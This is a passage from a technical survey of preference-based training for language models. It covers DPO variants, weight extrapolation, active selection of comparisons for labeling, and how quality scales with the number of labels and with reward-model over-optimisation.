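DPO lost all of its improvement on AlpacaEval 2 and fell below the starting model on Arena-Hard. SimPO nearly stopped working, perhaps because its loss doesn't tie the policy to the starting model. Both methods do well with their usual settings because training stops early, and the best DPO run barely reduced its loss.

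TGDPO converged faster with a larger alpha and performed about equally well at convergence for all three values tested. With alpha at 0.5, Zhu and colleagues evaluated the model after one pass over the data, which would be roughly 480 steps for a dataset of this size. They stopped after 60 steps with alpha at 1 and after 50 with alpha at 2. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 43.9%, 42.5% and 43.3%, respectively.

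This is a large saving in steps, but it doesn't count the DPO run that has to come first. The loss curves also aren't comparable, because TGDPO used a beta of 0.1 and DPO used 0.01. At the lower beta, a pair needs ten times the margin to reach the same loss, so DPO's loss would fall more slowly even if both policies changed equally fast.

The formula also does not make clear why the token rewards have such a strong effect. If the guiding DPO model makes a token 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does, g is only 0.01 in this setup. This changes the token's beta by 0.5% when alpha is 0.5 and by 2% when alpha is 2.

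Proposed improvements to DPO have not always outperformed it. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original once the results were corrected for the number of tests.

### Beta and the learning rate

With a lower beta, pairs keep their influence for longer. A pair's weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 20 when beta is 0.1, but at a margin of 200 when beta is 0.01. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, lowering DPO's beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.8% to 41.7%. This 6.9-point gain is about three times the gap between the better DPO run and TGDPO. But a lower beta also means the policy can drift further from the reference model, and for two smaller models they selected 0.1 after a search.

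A higher learning rate can replace some training steps. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on a fifth of the UltraFeedback pairs. Quadrupling the learning rate raised the model's average reward-model score from 4.37 to 5.33, about the same as the score with twice as many pairs at the original rate (5.30). Repeating the same pairs helped less. A second pass raised the score to 4.93, and a third lowered it to 4.47.

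Methods without a reference model need a more carefully chosen learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models on-policy with a reward model and an objective related to SimPO's. At a learning rate of one millionth, at which ordinary RLHF was stable, all the models quickly over-optimised. A rate ten times lower stabilised the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at half that rate. They ran each setting only once, so the 2.8-billion-parameter model's different behaviour may be due to chance.

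### Momentum across rounds

When developers run DPO in several on-policy rounds, they often use each round's policy as the next reference model. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, speed this up with momentum, which continues part of the way in the direction of the last change:

1. An ordinary on-policy round of DPO fits a new policy.
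2. The method extrapolates: log next = log fitted + alpha × (log fitted − log previous fitted), followed by normalisation. In practice, it applies this formula to the model's weights.
3. The extrapolated policy starts the next round. After the last round, the developers keep the fitted policy without extrapolating.

With the momentum parameter alpha at 0.3 and the same reward estimates in every round, three rounds move the policy as far as 3.69 rounds without momentum. He and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the gap to the best possible reward after T rounds shrinks like (1 − alpha) × beta / T, compared with beta / T without momentum. With limited data, their bound also includes a statistical error proportional to 1 / (beta × (1 − alpha)), which is 43% larger at alpha = 0.3 than without momentum.

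Both terms depend on alpha only through the product beta × (1 − alpha), so ordinary iterative DPO with a 30% lower beta would have the same guarantee, apart from differences in coverage. Nesterov's classical form of this momentum improves a rate of 1/T to 1/T², whereas here the gain is a constant factor.

He and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a reward model as the labeler. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 17.1%.

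| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 25.4% | 26.9% | 30.0% |
| With momentum | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.7% |

Two rounds with momentum nearly matched three without it, which would save about 20,000 comparisons and the computation for a third round. But the labels came from a model, and the theory gives no reason to expect the trained model to learn more from each label with momentum. The results are also noisy. When the researchers tried six values of alpha after the first round, the win rate varied between 24.4% and 28.2% with no clear pattern, so a final lead of 1.8 points isn't strong evidence. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, both methods finished slightly below the starting model.

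Momentum could also amplify mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that when noisy labels distort the policy in one round, using that policy as the next reference model passes the error on, and later rounds can make it worse. Extrapolation would push the policy further in the same wrong direction.

### Extrapolating the weights

Zheng and colleagues extrapolate once, after training has finished. Their method, ExPO, takes the weights before and after preference training and computes

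new weights = trained weights + alpha × (trained weights − starting weights)

They justify this extrapolation by how little DPO changes the weights. In one model, DPO moved the weights only about 1/28 as far as supervised fine-tuning had. Over such a short distance, quality should change roughly linearly, so moving the weights further in the same direction should improve it further, up to a point. They choose alpha, which sets how far to extrapolate, by generating responses to 1,000 prompts and scoring them with a reward model.

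| Share of DPO steps | Win rate after DPO | Best alpha | Win rate after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 8.0 | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 2.5 | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 0.5 | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 0.3 | 20.2% |

These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 8.7%. Extrapolating from a model trained for 20% of the steps beat full training and took about 3 GPU-hours instead of 12, including the search for alpha. The shorter run also trained on only a fifth of the 61,000 labelled pairs, but the reward model used to choose alpha needed labels of its own, so the method may not save labels overall.

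Extrapolation has a different effect from raising the learning rate. In the experiment with a fifth of the pairs, it raised the reward-model score to 6.08, compared with 5.33 from quadrupling the learning rate. Zheng and colleagues think that longer or faster training picks up more of the data's biases, such as a preference for length. When they put the pairs with the greatest length differences first, extrapolation gained almost nothing. Even with normal data, extrapolation nearly doubled the average response length, from 294 to 567 tokens.

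Extrapolation also improved twelve public chat models by up to 4.5 points, but one heavily trained model collapsed even with alpha at 0.1. In most cases, extrapolation magnified the effects of preference training on other abilities, including losses in mathematics.

Later work has mostly studied extrapolation in reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate extrapolation improves results on competition mathematics, but extrapolating too far worsens them because errors in the estimated direction grow with the distance. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) measures this growing error by predicting the weights of a small mathematics model from its first 75 training steps. By step 500, the predicted change was 2.7 times too large, and its similarity in direction to the real change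 had fallen from 0.72 to 0.35.

For programming, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) extrapolated along the line between two trained models. The share of problems solved hardly changed over a wide range. Fewer programs exceeded their time or memory limits, but more gave wrong answers.

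## Choosing which responses to compare

Even a training algorithm that converges quickly can't learn what the labels don't contain. If labelers only compare two versions of A, the bland answer from the earlier example, their labels give no information about C, the excellent response that the reference model rarely writes. Developers can instead choose which responses to compare, rather than using whatever the policy produces. In theory this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but in experiments with language models the savings have been smaller and less reliable, and random selection has sometimes worked just as well.

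### Contextual dueling bandits

The usual mathematical model of this problem is the contextual dueling bandit, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, apply to language models. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler can only find out which machine pays best by playing them. Here the context is a prompt, and the feedback comes from a duel between two responses:

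1. A prompt arrives.
2. The learner picks two responses to it.
3. A labeler chooses the better one.
4. The learner updates its estimates, and usually the policy too.

The regret of a duel is the reward of the best possible response minus the average reward of the two shown. In the example, where A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 3, showing A and B gives a regret of 2.5, while showing B and C gives a regret of 1. Liu and colleagues point out that regret matters when a chatbot asks its users to compare answers, because the users have to read the bad ones. When paid annotators compare the answers instead, bad answers do no harm and only the final policy matters, so the learner can explore more.

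Developers can change this loop by choosing which prompts to send to labelers, choosing which two of several responses to compare, or training the policy to write responses that it would otherwise rarely write. The first two methods only help with responses that already exist, so they can't select C if no candidate pair contains it.

### Three candidate pairs

Suppose the policy happens to have written all three responses, and developers have four reward models that fit the existing labels about equally well. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, so developers can set A's reward to 0 in each model.

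| Reward model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.3 |

There are three pairs to choose from. The spread in the next table is the standard deviation of the reward difference across the four models.

| Pair | Average difference | Spread | Spread minus difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
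| A and C | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Uncertainty sampling, a machine learning rule, picks A and B because that pair has the smallest estimated difference. It does not account for how well the developers already know that difference.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) picks the pair with the largest spread, A and C, because labeling it removes the most uncertainty about the rewards.

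Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that a wide spread doesn't matter if the better response is already clear. Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the spread, and picks B and C. If the spread is the half-width of a confidence interval, the interval for A and C runs from −0.3 to 4.7, so C is almost certainly better. The interval for B and C runs from −0.8 to 3.2, and its half-width would have to shrink by more than 0.8 to exclude zero.

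### Experimental design

Choosing measurements to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible is a branch of statistics called experimental design. In active preference optimization, the method of Das and colleagues, the spread comes from a formula instead of a set of reward models. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. If z is the difference between the two responses' features, then

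spread = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = sum over labeled pairs of p(1 − p) × z zᵀ, plus a small constant on the diagonal

H adds up the Fisher information from every label so far. With a single feature that differs by 1 within every pair, the spread is about 1 / √(n × p(1 − p)), the standard error from the section on how much one comparison reveals. At each step, the method picks the prompt and the pair with the largest spread. With many features, a label also reduces the spread of other pairs that differ in similar ways, so the method moves on to pairs that differ in ways the labels haven't yet covered.

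Das and colleagues prove that the worst error on any prompt then shrinks like 1/√T after T labels. They also prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a large error. In their example, all but one of N prompts test the same feature. If T is much smaller than N, a random sample probably misses the remaining prompt, and the learner ranks that prompt's responses in the wrong order. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the reward lost is about 9 units.

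But that is the error on the worst prompt. The learner gets the other 9,999 right, so its average loss is below 0.001. The theorem matters much more to a developer who can't tolerate one bad failure than to one who wants good answers on average.

An earlier method by Mehta and colleagues (2023) chose the prompt and one response actively but drew the other response at random. Das and colleagues argue that this wastes labels, because a random response nearly always loses. Their bound on the number of labels is also better, growing with 1/s instead of 1/s², where s is the smallest slope of the sigmoid. If reward differences can reach 5, this factor is about 150 instead of 23,000.

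Zhao and Jun show that a learner can waste many labels by choosing pairs only by their spread. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, and the two responses differ by 1 in every pair except the last, where they differ by a small amount epsilon. Under the largest-spread rule, the learner labels all the pairs about equally until it has settled the last one, which takes about d / epsilon² labels. Under Zhao and Jun's rule, it stops labeling each pair once the winner is clear, and needs only about d + 1 / epsilon². With 100 pairs and epsilon at 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

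This simple rule has no such guarantee in general. Zhao and Jun prove a general bound for a more complicated algorithm, which solves an optimisation problem in every round. It also collects a second label for every comparison at the end, because its final confidence interval is valid only if earlier answers didn't influence which pairs were chosen. Both methods are also designed to rank every pair correctly, which can waste labels, since misranking two responses whose rewards differ by 0.01 lowers a policy's reward by only 0.01.

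Real language models don't have a fixed list of features, so *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's gradients instead. Here z is the difference between the two responses' gradients of DPO's implicit reward, beta × log(pi / ref). A large spread means that training on the pair would move the policy in a direction that earlier labels haven't covered. The choice depends on the model being trained, as it should if different models have different gaps in knowledge.

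Several approximations make this practical. Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for LoRA's small added matrices, compress each gradient to about 8,000 numbers with a random projection, and select pairs in batches. They also scale every gradient to the same length, because long responses have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short ones. They report better results than existing selection methods on several models and datasets. Their theorem covers very wide, fully connected networks, and they argue that its conclusions extend to transformers.

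### What selection saved in practice

The largest reduction in labeled pairs comes from an easy task. Das and colleagues trained a GPT-2 reward model to recognise positive film reviews, using a pool of 5,000 labeled pairs. Active preference optimization produced a more accurate reward model with 5% of the pool than random selection did with 40%, an eightfold reduction. A policy trained with the reward model from 10% of the pool, chosen actively, beat one trained with the reward model from the random 40% in 60% of comparisons. A sentiment classifier supplied the labels, so careless or disagreeing labelers could not distort the selection.

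They also trained Gemma-2B on helpful and harmless dialogue. With 2,000 labels each, the active version again won 60% of comparisons. However, they had filled more than half of the pool with close pairs to show why careful selection matters, so an ordinary pool might give a smaller gain.

Zhao and Jun tested their simple rule on the same kind of dialogue data, with human labels. They froze Gemma 2 2B and trained only a final scoring layer, adding labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by their rule predicted people's choices better than those trained using random selection or four other methods. They then used the reward models to select the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models scored the responses selected using their rule higher on average than those selected using any of the five alternatives, though some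 of the differences were within the margin of error. Selecting among finished responses is a weaker test than training a policy, and Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the final language model.

### Thompson sampling

Selection rules based on uncertainty can use many labels on responses that are probably bad. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, favours responses that might be the best. It draws one reward function at random from those that fit the data, then chooses the response that would be best if that function were true. The draws vary while many different functions fit the data, so the learner explores, and it settles on the best response as more labels rule functions out.

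In the example, two of the four reward models rank C first, one ranks B first and one ranks A first, so C is the first response half the time. Liu and colleagues offer two ways to choose the second. For a service with real users, the learner keeps drawing reward models until one ranks a different response first, so both responses could plausibly be the best. For paid annotators, it picks the response whose chance of losing to the first varies most across the reward models. If the first is C, then under the four models its chance of beating B is 96%, 31%, 96% and 31%, and its chance of beating A is 99.7%, 85%, 94% and 21%. The chances against B vary slightly more, so B is the second response. Over many draws, this rule compares B with C three times in four and A with C the rest of the time.

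Exact Thompson sampling is impossible for a language model, because it requires a full probability distribution over reward functions and a search through every possible text. The practical version, SEA, approximates both:

1. The policy writes 20 responses to a prompt.
2. SEA picks one of 20 small reward models at random and selects the response which that model scores highest.
3. It selects the opponent about which the 20 reward models disagree most.
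4. A labeler compares the two. The reward models train on all the labels so far, and the policy trains on the new pairs with DPO or a similar loss.

After the first 1,000 samples, the preferences for about 30% of the policy's training pairs come from randomly chosen reward models instead of the labeler. These pairs give the policy more training data without using up labels.

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, a budget of 50,000 labels and three runs per setting. An 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels. SEA reached the same win rate as on-policy DPO with ordinary sampling using between a fifth and a half as many labels. It also outperformed the other methods when GPT-4o-mini, a noisier judge, provided the labels.

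SEA writes 20 responses per prompt where ordinary on-policy DPO writes two, so even with a fifth of the labels it generates at least twice as much text. Liu and colleagues also give no theoretical bound on the number of labels SEA needs. A later section covers information-directed exploration, a related approach, at a larger scale.

### Why ordinary sampling can fail

SEA can choose only among responses the policy has written. If none of 20 samples includes C, SEA has the same problem as any other on-policy method. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call ordinary on-policy sampling "passive exploration" and prove that it can need exponentially many samples.

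A case with two possible responses shows why. Suppose the good one is better by 1 unit, and the reference model writes it with probability exp(−1 / (2 × beta)). A policy that always wrote the good response would incur a KL penalty of beta × log(1 / probability) = 0.5, leaving a net gain of 0.5. But until the good response is sampled, every pair contains two copies of the bad one, so the policy learns nothing from the labels. The good response turns up about once in 22,000 samples at beta = 0.05, and about once in 485 million at beta = 0.025.

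The theorem of Xie and colleagues says that for any beta below about 0.087, some reference model exists for which on-policy DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the optimum for

(1/2) × exp(1 / (8 × beta)) rounds

with one label per round. This comes to about 134,000 labels at beta = 0.01 and 36 billion at beta = 0.005. What matters is beta relative to the size of the rewards, so a beta of 0.1 can cause the same trouble if rewards are ten times larger. The result doesn't contradict the gains from on-policy rounds in the section on rare responses. Those gains require a first batch larger than the coverage number, which in this example is itself exponential in 1/beta.

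### Optimism and counts

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism, which means treating each response as being as good as the evidence allows. By trying the response that then looks best, the learner either finds a valuable response or gets labels that soon correct its estimate. With the four reward models, adding the spread to the average score gives 0 for A, 2.5 for B and 4.7 for C, so an optimistic learner tries C.

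The oldest way to add optimism is a count-based bonus. The standard error of a response's estimated reward falls roughly as 1/√n after n comparisons, so the learner adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n to the response's score. If response A has appeared 900 times, B 100 times and C once, a bonus of 2/√n adds 0.07 to A's score, 0.2 to B's and 2 to C's. Language models almost never write the same long response twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one. Researchers therefore count features instead of whole responses. The spread formula of Das and colleagues counts features this way, and it would reduce to an ordinary count if every response had its own feature. The bonus in the hybrid method of Bose and colleagues serves the same purpose.

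A bonus on the score helps to choose among existing responses. To make the policy write new ones, Xie and colleagues add one term to the DPO loss. In their method, XPO, the current policy writes one response in each pair and the reference model writes the other, and training minimises

XPO loss = DPO loss + alpha × log pi(reference model's response | x)

The added term lowers the probability of the responses the reference model usually writes. This is a form of optimism because, in the formula for the optimal policy, one response's probability falls when another's reward rises. In the example with beta at 0.5, the optimal policy gives A 54% of the probability when C is worth 3, and would give it 46% if C were worth 4. Giving A less probability than the labels require therefore amounts to assuming that some other response is better than has yet been shown. The DPO part of the loss keeps that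 assumption consistent with the labels collected so far.

Xie and colleagues prove that the number of labels XPO needs depends on coverability rather than on how well the reference model covers the best responses. Coverability is the coverage number that the best possible sampling distribution could achieve against every policy under consideration. With three responses, coverability is at most 3, because sampling each equally often gives a coverage number of at most 3. The reference model's coverage number is about 10,000 at beta = 0.1.

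For open-ended text, coverability could still be enormous unless good responses share features. The proof also requires an exact minimum of the XPO loss, which is hard to find because the added term makes the problem non-convex. Real training takes small gradient steps instead. When the bonus lowers the probability of common responses, very little of that probability may move to C because of the squeezing effect described in the previous section.

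XPO's first experiment used Llama-3-8B, three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each and a model as the labeler. XPO scored 2 points higher than the same procedure without the bonus on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 points higher on Arena-Hard, though Xie and colleagues caution that results can vary by 3 to 4 points between training runs. When Liu and colleagues tested XPO, it ended slightly ahead of ordinary on-policy DPO with the 1-billion-parameter model but behind it with the larger ones. It did finish ahead when GPT-4o-mini was the labeler.

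### Avoiding the exponential cost of large rewards

XPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/beta, but the number of labels in its bound still grows like exp(4R), where R is the range of possible rewards. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute this growth to the choice of opponent, the response that others are compared against. Suppose two responses have rewards of 5 and 6, and labelers compare each with an opponent whose reward is 0. Labelers prefer the two responses 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and separating those rates by two standard errors takes about 2,000 comparisons for each response. If the opponent's reward is 5, the rates are 50% and 73%, and about 35 comparisons for each response are enough.

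A strong opponent isn't available at the start, so their method, SE-POPO, builds one in stages:

1. The reference model serves as the first opponent.
2. The policy trains to beat the opponent, with a bonus for responses that might plausibly beat it.
3. The resulting policy becomes the opponent for the next stage.
4. The process repeats for about R stages.

Every stage makes progress even if the opponent is weak. When the best response is far better than the opponent's, it wins almost every time, and a policy that wins nearly as often must be better than the opponent by at least some constant amount. After about R stages, the opponent is close enough to the best response for win rates to be informative. From then on, a policy whose win rate is 1 percentage point below the best possible loses at most 0.2 × R in reward, with no exponential factor.

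In the example, XPO would mostly compare C with A, the reference model's usual answer. SE-POPO would compare C with B once the policy had learned to write B.

The bound on the number of labels SE-POPO needs grows like R⁷. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, while exp(4R) is about 485 million. Neither number is a usable estimate of the labels needed, but R⁷ does grow much more slowly than exp(4R) as R increases. The proof assumes a very small beta, and its basic form also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features.

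Chen and colleagues ran a simpler version in their experiments. The full bonus requires new responses from the policy during every update, which was too slow, so they kept only the part that lowers the probability of the opponent's responses. They prove that this simplification changes little when beta is small enough. It also makes the implemented bonus much like XPO's. The experiments used three rounds in total, whereas the theorem requires R stages with many rounds in each.

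The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Both experiments used 8-billion-parameter Llama models and three rounds, but different prompts and labelers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Starting model | DPO without a bonus | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 9.1% | 27.3% | 29.4% | not run |
| Chen and colleagues | 10.2% | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |

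The three methods in the second experiment were much closer, at 72.4%, 73.0% and 73.3%, when the reward model that had supplied the training labels judged their answers to new prompts. SE-POPO's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the bonus, which rewards low probabilities and so favours longer text.

The two teams disagree about which model should write the second response in each comparison. Xie and colleagues show that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop it from exploring when beta is small. Chen and colleagues argue that a fixed reference model soon loses every comparison. After they ran DPO without a bonus for three rounds, the policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when the current policy had written both responses, and 89.4% when the reference model had written one. This small difference favours drawing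 both from the current policy, but the experiment doesn't test the case that concerns Xie and colleagues, in which good responses almost never appear.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection in on-policy DPO with the active preference learning method of Muldrew and colleagues (2024). The active method keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning the lowest average log-probability. Among those prompts, it picks the response pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. The study tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each task. The labelers were several reward models and GPT-5 models.

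Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. In earlier tests by Liu and colleagues, the same method saved many labels with a 1-billion-parameter model, but with a 6.9-billion-parameter model it performed almost the same as ordinary sampling.

Active selection made Gemma-2B more stable. When the model trained for harmlessness with random pairs, some runs collapsed, and its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with two of the labelers. With active selection, its accuracy barely changed. The benefit was much smaller for the other models, and win rate never clearly improved.

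One likely reason for the failure is that entropy is a poor measure of how much the model can learn from the labels. A prompt for a short story has high entropy because there are many ways to write one, even if the model can already predict exactly which stories readers will prefer. The formula also adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so it favours prompts with long answers. The method then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which are those where the policy already strongly favours one response. If the policy favours the right one, it learns almost nothing from the label. SEA's reward models come closer to estimating how uncertain the outcome of a comparison remains given the existing labels.

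A rule can also choose pairs that are uncertain only because they are close, or because people disagree about them. More labels won't remove this uncertainty. Zhao and Jun simulated this with 60 easy pairs and 40 close ones that all tested the same feature. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on the close pairs and gained little information about the other features, so it did significantly worse than every other method, including random selection. The problem could be worse with real labelers, because a rule that selects uncertain outcomes would tend to choose the pairs on which people disagree.

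Random selection has the advantage of representing the prompts that users actually send. A rule that seeks out unusual cases improves responses to the prompts the model handles worst at the expense of common ones, while most evaluations measure average performance. Oh and colleagues suggest that when a capable model writes fresh responses to varied prompts, almost any pair is informative, so selection adds little. That would also explain why the gains in Liu and colleagues' tests faded as models grew, but not why SEA kept its advantage at 6.9 billion parameters.

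Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their result counts against that rule more than against active selection in general. Their cost comparison also depends on cheap labels from models. If each label took an hour of a doctor's time, a developer might accept 20 times the computation if the rule reduced the number of labels even modestly.

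## How quality grows with the number of labels

Preference datasets have grown several thousandfold since 2019. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 labels to teach a model a simple writing style and 60,000 to teach it to summarise. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank responses to about 33,000 prompts, which gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many responses each ranking contained. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of 40 million labelled pairs, of which 26 million remained after curation. People can't judge that many pairs, so the Skywork team had people verify part of the data and used language models, guided by those judgments, to extend it.

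The effect of the extra labels on quality is harder to establish, because RLHF trains the reward model on labels but the policy on prompts, which need no new labels.

### More labels or more prompts

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, varied both kinds of data on a mixture of chat, mathematics and programming. When they trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward model's scores rose throughout, but results on most reasoning tests improved quickly at first and then barely improved.

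Extra responses to each prompt also brought diminishing returns. A 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7% on five tests before reinforcement learning. Training it with a 32-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 53.5% with four responses per prompt and 53.6% with sixteen.

Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 marked solutions each, then used them to pick the best of 4 or 64 new solutions. Accuracy rose with the number of questions and the number of solutions per question, but for a given amount of data, more questions helped more than extra solutions. They recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model, and a moderate number of good prompts for the policy. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) supports the advice about prompts. Raising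 the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts.

Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. The average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. The larger policy may have had less room to improve, or the 32-billion-parameter reward model may not have been good enough to improve it further.

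In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the plateau came from adding prompts for the policy, and the reward model's training data consisted of marked mathematics solutions. The experiments therefore don't show that RLHF barely benefits from more preference data, although later papers sometimes cite them as evidence for this.

### Where true quality peaks

The scores that kept rising while test results stalled are a mild case of over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to raise its reward-model score in ways that people don't value. Measuring this with human labelers would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on these labels,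 optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward follows

gain = d × (alpha − c × log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one, it follows

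gain = d × (alpha − c × d)

The constants alpha and c differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Alpha measures how fast quality rises at first, and c how fast the reward model's mistakes catch up. The peak for reinforcement learning follows from the first formula:

1. The slope of the gain with respect to d is alpha − c × log d − c.
2. The slope is zero when log d = alpha / c − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(alpha / c − 1).
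3. At that point alpha − c × log d equals c, so the gain at the peak is c × d.
4. The gain is back to zero when log d = alpha / c. This is 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times its KL divergence.

The next table uses invented constants, with alpha at 1, to compare a weaker reward model with a better one.

| KL divergence | Gain with c = 0.4 | Gain with c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
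| 4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.8 (peak) | 2.5 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 106 | 0.7 | 3.1 (peak) |
| 200 | −0.8 | 2.9 |

The two reward models are equally useful for a short training run, but in a long one, cutting c by a quarter raises the best achievable gain by about 70% and lets the policy reach five times the KL divergence before its performance starts to fall.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models have a lower c, while alpha hardly changes in reinforcement learning. More labels also raised the peak and reduced over-optimisation, but no simple formula related the constants to the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same labels was no substitute for new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, while one pass over 8,000 reduced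 it to 0.655. The 2,000-comparison threshold probably depends on the task, since Das and colleagues trained a useful judge of film reviews with about 250 well-chosen labels.

The decline in true quality has to come from the reward model going wrong on responses unlike those it learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random error can't explain the decline. If each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both vary equally, selecting for high scores still raises true quality, though only half as fast as the score.

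One prompt in the study was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Among 10 candidate answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a sentence about the swirling winds of a tornado highest. That score was almost four times the sponge's, whereas the gold model scored the tornado sentence far lower.

In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy from moving past the point where true reward peaks, but it didn't raise the true reward at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

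Collecting new labels during training should help more. If developers train a new reward model in each of k equal stages, and alpha and c stay the same, the formula has an extra term, c × d × log k. With alpha at 1 and c at 0.4, four stages would raise the peak gain from 1.8 to 7.2. That increase is implausibly large, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the stages become short.

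### Newer measurements

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithm.

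Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the dependence on the number of labels that Gao and colleagues couldn't pin down. They treat the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others.
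2. The best of N draws is on average at most sigma × √(2 × log N) above the mean. The labels can therefore support a gain of at most about sigma × √(2 × log(2M)).
3. A policy within a KL divergence of K from the reference model can gain at most sigma × √(2K), however much its developers know.
4. The smaller limit applies, so the gain grows like √min(log M, K).

By this formula, 20,000 labels allow a gain of up to 4.6 standard deviations, 200,000 allow up to 5.1, and a million allow up to 5.4. The formula also suggests letting the policy drift only until K reaches log M, because further drift increases exploitation of the reward model without any more real improvement.

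Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used those models to choose among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The gain clearly grows very slowly with the number of labels, but it is less certain that it follows √(log M) rather than log M. The trend persisted when they used noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

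The experiment selected among finished responses and didn't train a policy. The theory also assumes that developers choose all the pairs without knowing anything about the responses' rewards. On-policy training violates this assumption because earlier labels help the policy produce better responses for the next comparison.

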